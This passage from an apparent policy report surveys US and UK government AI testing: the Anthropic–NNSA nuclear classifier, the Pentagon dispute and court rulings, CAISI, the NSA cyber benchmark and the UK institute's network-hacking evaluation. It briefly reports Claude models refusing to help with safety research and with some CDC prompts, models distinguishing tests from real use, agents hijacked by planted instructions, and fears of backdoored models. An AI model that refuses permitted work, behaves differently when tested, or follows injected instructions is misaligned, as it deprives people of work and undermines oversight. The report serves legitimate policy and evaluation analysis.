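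Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that the order did not settle whether the platform would serve science broadly or mainly national security. They also worried that AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. When they wrote in December 2025, the government had withdrawn its policy on such research and had not finished the replacement. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* argues that DOE should be selective about which parts of the platform it builds itself. AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reports concerns about the rest of DOE's science budget. If Genesis takes money from ordinary research grants, scientists will have more reason to work on its priority subjects, which do not yet include alignment.

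Gil told Axios that Congress should pass a bipartisan law to make the Genesis Mission permanent. Such a law could also require DOE to have the platform's agents tested for deception and to collect incident reports from every laboratory and university that uses the platform. A future president could cancel the executive order unilaterally, but would need Congress to repeal those requirements.

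## Anthropic's nuclear safety tests and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, one of the companies that contributed to the Genesis Mission in October 2026, had spent much of that year fighting the government in court. Since 2024 it had been working with NNSA to test whether its AI model, Claude, could help someone make a nuclear weapon. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The dispute did not concern the nuclear safety tests, but NNSA still told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

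### Testing Claude for nuclear risk

An AI company can't easily test a model for nuclear risk by itself, because the people who know which answers would help a bomb-maker are often not allowed to tell the company. Anthropic began a partnership with NNSA in April 2024 to address this. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude in a secure environment, which means they tried to draw dangerous information out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in October 2024 President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

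Anthropic's account of the partnership does not include results from the red teaming, but it describes the classifier for nuclear conversations that followed. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories, as a spam filter does. NNSA listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a security classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.

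Checking the classifier was harder because NNSA could not share classified facts and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

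This was a clever way to cooperate without exchanging secrets. But the indicators and the example prompts both came from NNSA, so a high score shows only that the classifier recognises the kind of conversation NNSA described. Someone who disguises a question might still get past it.

### What the classifier's scores can establish

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported that the system had caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

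About 27% of the prompts were harmless, judging by these percentages. The classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of weapons prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, so weapons prompts were about 73% of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2). Anthropic said only that there were "hundreds" of prompts. If there were 300, about 219 were weapons prompts and 81 were harmless.

Even with 81 out of 81 prompts right, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7%. This estimate uses the statistical rule of thumb that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*.

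Whether 3.7% is a lot depends on how rare real weapons queries are. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier should catch nine or ten of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| True false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flagged conversations that are real attempts |
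|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 3,700 | About 1 in 390 |
| 1% | About 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | About 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 10 | About half |

A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is consistent with every row. Anthropic would need about 3,000 consecutive harmless prompts without a mistake to rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1%. The detection rate is more certain. Based on 219 prompts, it is between 91% and 97%, though only for prompts like those in the test.

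The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending Claude dangerous questions without knowing it was running. That is encouraging because they had not tailored their questions to the classifier, but Anthropic did not say how many it caught or missed.

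Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Anthropic could share the method because NNSA, a weapons agency, had prepared the indicators for people without access to its secrets.

The red teaming tested what Claude would tell a determined user, and the classifier is meant to detect users with bad intentions, so both address misuse rather than alignment. Claude could do perfectly on both and still hide a failed simulation from a physicist who trusted it.

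### Claude at Livermore and in the Pentagon

While NNSA was helping to test Claude for safety, its laboratories were also becoming customers. In July 2025, after a pilot and an event where about 3,200 employees saw Claude in use, Lawrence Livermore gave its whole staff of about 10,000 access to it. Anthropic listed uses such as fusion research, writing code for supercomputers, and analysing data on releases of nuclear or chemical material into the air.

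US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now also calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work supplied through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin also described how much control Anthropic had over the model.

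For commercial customers, Anthropic trains Claude to follow human intentions, monitors conversations for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has much weaker monitoring. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon does with the model, and it can't alter or shut down a deployed copy.

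The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before it goes into service. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Outsiders have no role in them either, so the tests are not independent safety research.

### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for defence customers already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions. It kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without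 human involvement.

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that training and testing had shown Claude was not yet reliable enough, and that a mistake could be grave. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon runs operations. On surveillance, the company argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

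Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. But it accepted that the Pentagon makes the military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The reliability argument is stronger than the surveillance argument, because a developer that has tested a model for years may well know more than a customer about how it fails. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question, and a company has no special standing to answer it. Anthropic's best reply is that it was only deciding what its own product would do, since the Pentagon could buy another.

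### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on military action, and that officials answerable to the president and the public decide what to do within those limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

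Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, thought Anthropic wanted a part in operational decisions. He said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a defence official's similar account of a later meeting. According to the official, Amodei was asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and he answered that it could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence.

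Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

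The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the most persuasive version of the Pentagon's argument, which is that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk for operations whatever its intentions. A commander with minutes to act needs to know beforehand what a tool will do.

That is a good argument against having to call a company for permission, but it is less convincing against two written limits. The Pentagon had worked under those limits for about two years, and Lin found that it had recorded no security concern about Anthropic in that time. The word "lawful" also leaves much open, and the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what it covers.

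### The order to stop

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

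Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

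Officials produced the formal reasons afterwards. Michael's four-page memo is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, provided the assessment instead. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

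### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, on the majority's reading |
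| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld by two judges to one |

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them in August. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach into a deployed copy of Claude, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would. Lin reasoned that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and that officials had not shown they had considered milder measures. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. Lin also struck down Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

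The Justice Department had already backed away from the broadest reading of Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the department assured the court that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, weighing military needs during an active conflict against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic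 does it". Anthropic might be unable to change a deployed copy, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever.

Katsas also saw a danger that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly in the middle of an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", which appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", should cover only deceptive acts.

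The courts could reach different results on the designations because the laws differ, and the majority in Washington said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Hegseth tied the deadline to the contract term, which supports that finding. However, Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk, which is hard to explain if only the contract mattered.

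On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, while civilian agencies appear free to use it.

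### What happened to the nuclear work

On March 2, the first working day after Trump's order, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" on NNSA-funded projects wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. A spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

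The pause probably covered the nuclear tests, since they involve using Claude. Lin's injunction lifted the legal pressure after less than four weeks, and in August Lin ruled that the Energy Department's orders had been unlawful. But the injunction did not require NNSA to resume testing, and it is unclear whether the agency has.

Even a short gap in testing can matter. Anthropic announced Mythos, a powerful new model, on April 7, five weeks after the stop-work orders. If the tests had not resumed by then, the company would have had to judge the model's nuclear risk without the people best qualified to do so.

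The classifier was in a better position because Anthropic already had the indicators and was running the system on its own traffic, so the government could not switch it off by cancelling a contract. But it will presumably get worse over time if NNSA does not help update the indicators as people find new ways to phrase their questions.

The instruction to pause use of Claude should have applied to Livermore, because it is an NNSA laboratory, but it is unclear whether its 10,000 staff lost access or for how long. Losing a chat assistant for a month would be a nuisance for most of them, but worse for a team whose software depended on Claude.

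By October Anthropic had regained enough favour with the Energy Department to join the companies supplying the Genesis Mission. This was possible because Lin had struck down the government-wide ban, and the designation that survived in court in Washington concerns the Pentagon's supply chain, not the Energy Department's.

The government's attitude had also softened well before then. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to press reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model.

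The Pentagon has also joined the Genesis Mission, so an Energy Department scientist could use Claude on the shared platform while a Pentagon colleague on the same project might not be allowed to. Somebody would have to decide whether a Pentagon researcher who reaches Claude through the Energy Department's computers is using it in a Pentagon system.

### Whether a supplier can bind the government

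Anthropic's limits applied for about two years, so a supplier's terms can last for a while. But the company had no way of telling whether the Pentagon followed them. It relied on the department's lawyers and contractors to obey the policy, and on someone telling it if they did not. Asking contractors is one of the few ways a supplier can find out. An Anthropic executive did ask one about an operation, though the court record leaves the reasons unclear, and Michael later used the question as evidence against the company.

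Limits that a company trains into a model are more effective, because they work even when the company cannot see what users are doing. But they can also make the model wrongly refuse requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, training a model to refuse a military task could count as manipulating the product to deny its function, even if the company announces the limit in advance. Suppliers are therefore most likely to be excluded for using the safeguard that is most likely to work. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

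OpenAI's experience suggests that the Pentagon objects less to the limits themselves than to a company enforcing them. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance, and that the department already "reflects them in law and policy". Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater". If OpenAI's terms only restate current law and policy, they give little protection against changes to either.

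A supplier can refuse to let the government use its own model, but it cannot stop the government from using another company's model for the same purpose. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. If Americans want a limit on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons that applies to whichever company wins the contract, Congress will have to pass it.

### Testing during a contract dispute

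Trump's order covered all use of Anthropic's technology and made no exception for testing it. The lack of an exception made no sense by the government's own reasoning. Michael warned in his memo that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and if the government believed this, it had more reason than before to examine the model. An exemption for safety tests would not have weakened the Pentagon's position in its negotiations.

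Lin thought that the Pentagon's existing tests addressed the concern about poisoned models, mainly because the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. That is reasonable legally, but the technical question is far from settled, because a model with a hidden flaw can still do well in tests and neither side proposed bringing in alignment evaluators with access to the weights.

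NNSA's tests were vulnerable because the agency was part of a government that also bought Claude. A tester that buys nothing from Anthropic should be less vulnerable, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, comes closer to that. But CAISI would still have to obey a presidential order, and several Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products from their systems that March.

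## Civilian government testers in classified settings

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. Unlike NNSA, it has no weapons programme that could come to depend on AI models. Five companies let it examine models before release, and their agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work within a civilian department in London. In December 2026 the institute published a test in which two American models broke into a simulated company network. CAISI has also tested unreleased models from American companies, but little is publicly known about those tests beyond the fact that they took place.

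### Five companies and forty evaluations

CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards body. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. Most documents about the centre's work still call it CAISI.

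Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to government testing in 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older partnerships were continuing on updated terms. All five companies take part voluntarily. By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

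Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for evaluating capabilities, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to give detailed information about them, and someone may find a way around the refusal. These versions are less useful for evaluating alignment, because they may behave differently from the ones customers use. An alignment tester would want to test both.

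NIST says the agreements "support" testing in classified environments, wording that permits such testing but does not require it. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* made the plan sound more definite, reporting that CAISI would test the models in those environments. Nobody has announced how many of the 40 evaluations took place in a classified setting, if any did.

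### How other agencies take part

CAISI knows the companies, but other agencies know the secrets. The two meet in a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the original members:

- the Pentagon, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own
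- DOE and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Their staff can join an evaluation directly, and they give CAISI feedback through the taskforce. If CAISI wanted to know whether an unreleased model could help someone build a radiological weapon, DOE scientists could write the questions and mark the answers, much as NNSA did when it tested Claude, while CAISI dealt with the company.

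CAISI has not identified whose computers a classified test would use. Each member of the taskforce lends it "technical infrastructure", so the test might run at a DOE laboratory or on an intelligence agency's machine. For an ordinary test, the company can keep the model on its own computers and let the testers send it questions, but this would expose any secrets in the questions to the company. A classified test therefore probably needs a copy of the model on a classified machine. The owner of that machine would be responsible for protecting the weights, and the machine's authorising official would have a say in whether the test could go ahead.

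The agency that supplies classified information normally decides how to label it, and anything derived from that information keeps the label. CAISI's position as chair therefore does not give it control over other agencies' secrets. If DOE writes the questions for a nuclear test, DOE's rules will determine who can read the results, even though a Commerce Department body organised the work.

NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and "driving voluntary product improvements", so the companies learn something from the testing. How much they learn from a classified test would depend on whether they employ people with the right clearance, or whether the agency prepares a version that others may read. The public is not entitled to this information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic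 and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The NSA's secret benchmark

A month after announcing the new agreements, CAISI lost the lead on measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring this ability. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

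The Commerce Department's only role in this part of the order is through the director of NIST, whom the lead agencies must consult, among others. This role was added late. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found that a May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation. The draft also allowed the government 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

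The order is ambiguous about who decides what developers and researchers may learn. It says that the agencies will share assessments with them "as appropriate", and then that the director of the NSA makes "such a determination". That phrase could refer to sharing the assessments or only to deciding which models are covered. Senator Ted Budd took it to include sharing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). On that reading, the director can stop a company from seeing the results for its own model.

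A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd wrote in response to the report. Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the agency and CAISI work together and to allow CAISI to publish "to the extent possible".

The rest of the process has been just as hard to see. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework on August 3 but did not disclose the document or the measures it uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to read the framework because lawmakers were working on laws on the same subject. Another group, Protect Democracy, requested the records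 and sued. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. The reasons for also keeping the threshold, the timetable and any appeals procedure secret are less clear. A company can't easily judge whether to volunteer for a process whose rules it hasn't read, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply those rules evenly.

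The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, so a bad score does not by itself stop a release. But the government can stop one by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The power to require this is much stronger than any in CAISI's agreements.

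### What CAISI has published

CAISI's best-known public evaluations are of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published one in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. Nextgov/FCW summarised the conclusion as poor performance in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. The 2025 report also tested for hijacking, in which an AI agent encounters malicious instructions while doing a task for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the US models in the comparison. Because the report is public, companies can use this finding when choosing a model and researchers can try to replicate it.

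By contrast, the public knows about the evaluations of unreleased models only because NIST mentioned them, without naming the models or describing the findings. Access partly explains the difference. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could test them without asking the company. A US developer that lends an unreleased model can require confidentiality, and might stop lending models if CAISI embarrassed it.

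The choice of what to publish also suits the government, which wants buyers to prefer American AI. Budd's letter praises the DeepSeek reports partly for steering businesses away from Chinese platforms. But working with a company does not in itself rule out publication. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor published results from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran jointly with the UK institute.

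Some work has appeared since the reported instruction in June. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI on a subject the government chose. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on about 30 models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

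Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the test data is "held out", meaning developers cannot train on it. DualChem therefore shows that testers can protect a sensitive test and still publish the results. But a company released DualChem, and most of its findings are about models in general, so it does not show that CAISI is again free to publish its own evaluations of American models.

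### The UK institute and the Astra test

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but some of its staff come from the security services. The institute has reserved time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that also serves academic researchers. The machine's 5,448 Nvidia chips give it slightly more computing power than Nagar and Eaves estimated for all of NAIRR, the American programme for civilian AI research.

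Isambard-AI is an unusual shared machine because its reserved hours go to a government tester rather than a weapons programme. The institute can use them to study models whose weights it holds, without asking a defence agency for computing time. The reserved hours are less useful for studying models that a company keeps on its own servers.

On December 1, 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, an evaluation of two OpenAI models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. Its designers hardened it and did not deliberately plant a way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

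The report also discloses the test conditions. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would be harder than the test. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Readers can allow for these conditions when they judge the result, but outsiders could not have accounted for the same error in a classified test.

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. This lets the public partly check a rating the company gave itself. The information does not help attackers, who would need to know the particular flaws the models found and how the models exploited them.

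| | DeepSeek models (CAISI) | Unreleased models (CAISI) | Astra models (UK institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model named? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is the result? | Weaker than US models in accuracy, security and cost | Unknown | Compromised the network in every completed run |
| Are the test conditions public? | Yes | No | Yes, including a setup error |
| Did the tester need the developer's cooperation? | No | Yes | Yes, to turn off safeguards |

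In both of the last two columns, a civilian government body depended on a company's goodwill to test a sensitive capability, but only the British one published its findings. The UK institute's position is not entirely secure either, since OpenAI could refuse it access to the next model.

### How far either institute tests alignment

NIST describes CAISI's evaluations in terms of capabilities, security and international competition. The taskforce covers similar subjects: nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. All of these concern how a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. The hijacking test on DeepSeek comes closer to alignment because it examines whose instructions an agent follows, but the threat is still an outside attacker. CAISI may also run alignment evaluations that it does not publish.

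The June order has the same emphasis, as its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats. A memorandum Trump issued three days after the order is a partial exception. It tells the national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency would need something like an alignment evaluation to know whether a system met that description, and the agencies that want to use the systems would be responsible for checking.

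The UK institute tests alignment and has published its methods. In a 2026 case study, it used four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company to check whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, which could slow that research even without any intent to sabotage it. Both models could also distinguish tests from real use when asked, which makes the lack of confirmed sabotage less reassuring.

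Neither institute has described an alignment evaluation of a model on a classified network, but a tester with security clearance could probably run the UK case study, with few changes, on a classified copy of a model.

### The Accord and the intelligence director's task force

The government's latest plan for checking alignment relies on the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", part of what the administration calls its Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out its four layers:

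1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing it.

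The Accord does not replace CAISI's agreements, and the two involve different sets of companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five companies working with CAISI in May.

The companies have since agreed on dates with a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

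Each company will hire its own auditor, which is a weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the developers or by assessors they have chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to embed outside assessors, so the Accord may change more at the other companies. The audits are also rather narrow, since they assess whether a company's controls are operating as intended. If those controls don't include checks for a model that deceives its users, an auditor could approve them without noticing the omission. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the December announcement describes monitoring alignment mainly as a way to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly.

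The Accord may have little effect on copies of models used in classified settings. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, so an auditor hired by Anthropic would have no logs to inspect. The auditor could still examine the model before Anthropic delivers it.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is one of the vice chairs. At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). One is "model control and accountability", which could well include alignment. The task force has 120 days for its work, until about mid-February 2027.

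So far the task force has negotiated dates and asked for advice, and it has no announced power to test a model or punish a company. But its leadership matters because its recommendations could determine who does the testing in future. Its leaders, an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official who has fought a supplier over contract terms, may not prioritize publication.

### Civilian testers with clearances or defence agencies

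The NSA has a stronger claim than a civilian body to test AI models' most dangerous cyber capabilities. It employs some of the world's best hackers, and it may be able to tell whether a flaw found by a model is new or already exploited by other governments. It also has classified computers and long experience keeping secrets. If a civilian body were added, more people would know the secrets, and there would be another place where someone might steal a model.

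However, the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and press reports say it has begun using Anthropic's Mythos. Such an agency may want the very capabilities that alarm a tester, so it could have reasons to keep a finding from the developer or delay a fix. Its dual role in the benchmark adds to the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

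The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. Their assessments would help with technical errors, but these centres work under contract to the Pentagon, so they would depend on the department that wants to use the model.

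A civilian tester with a clearance can read the secret questions without belonging to an organisation that wants to use the answers. Companies may also be more candid with a standards body than with an intelligence agency or a customer. But CAISI still needs other agencies' knowledge and perhaps their computers. If the press report is right, the White House could stop it from publishing with a single instruction, even though it is in a civilian department. Staff with clearances would also have to submit anything they wrote about classified work for official review.

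The Astra report is the best evidence for the civilian side, because it disclosed an alarming result about hacking, the subject the June order keeps most secret, without revealing a method. Defence agencies have a good case for running tests when the questions are secret, but a much weaker case for withholding the model's name, the conditions and the overall result. Alignment tests mostly use invented situations, so there is little reason for defence agencies to be in charge of them. CAISI already works with DOE through the taskforce, so it could ask to run a published alignment test on a classified model such as the copy of o3 at Los Alamos. DOE would have to agree, and CAISI would need permission to release the score.

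## Europe's civilian supercomputers open to defence work

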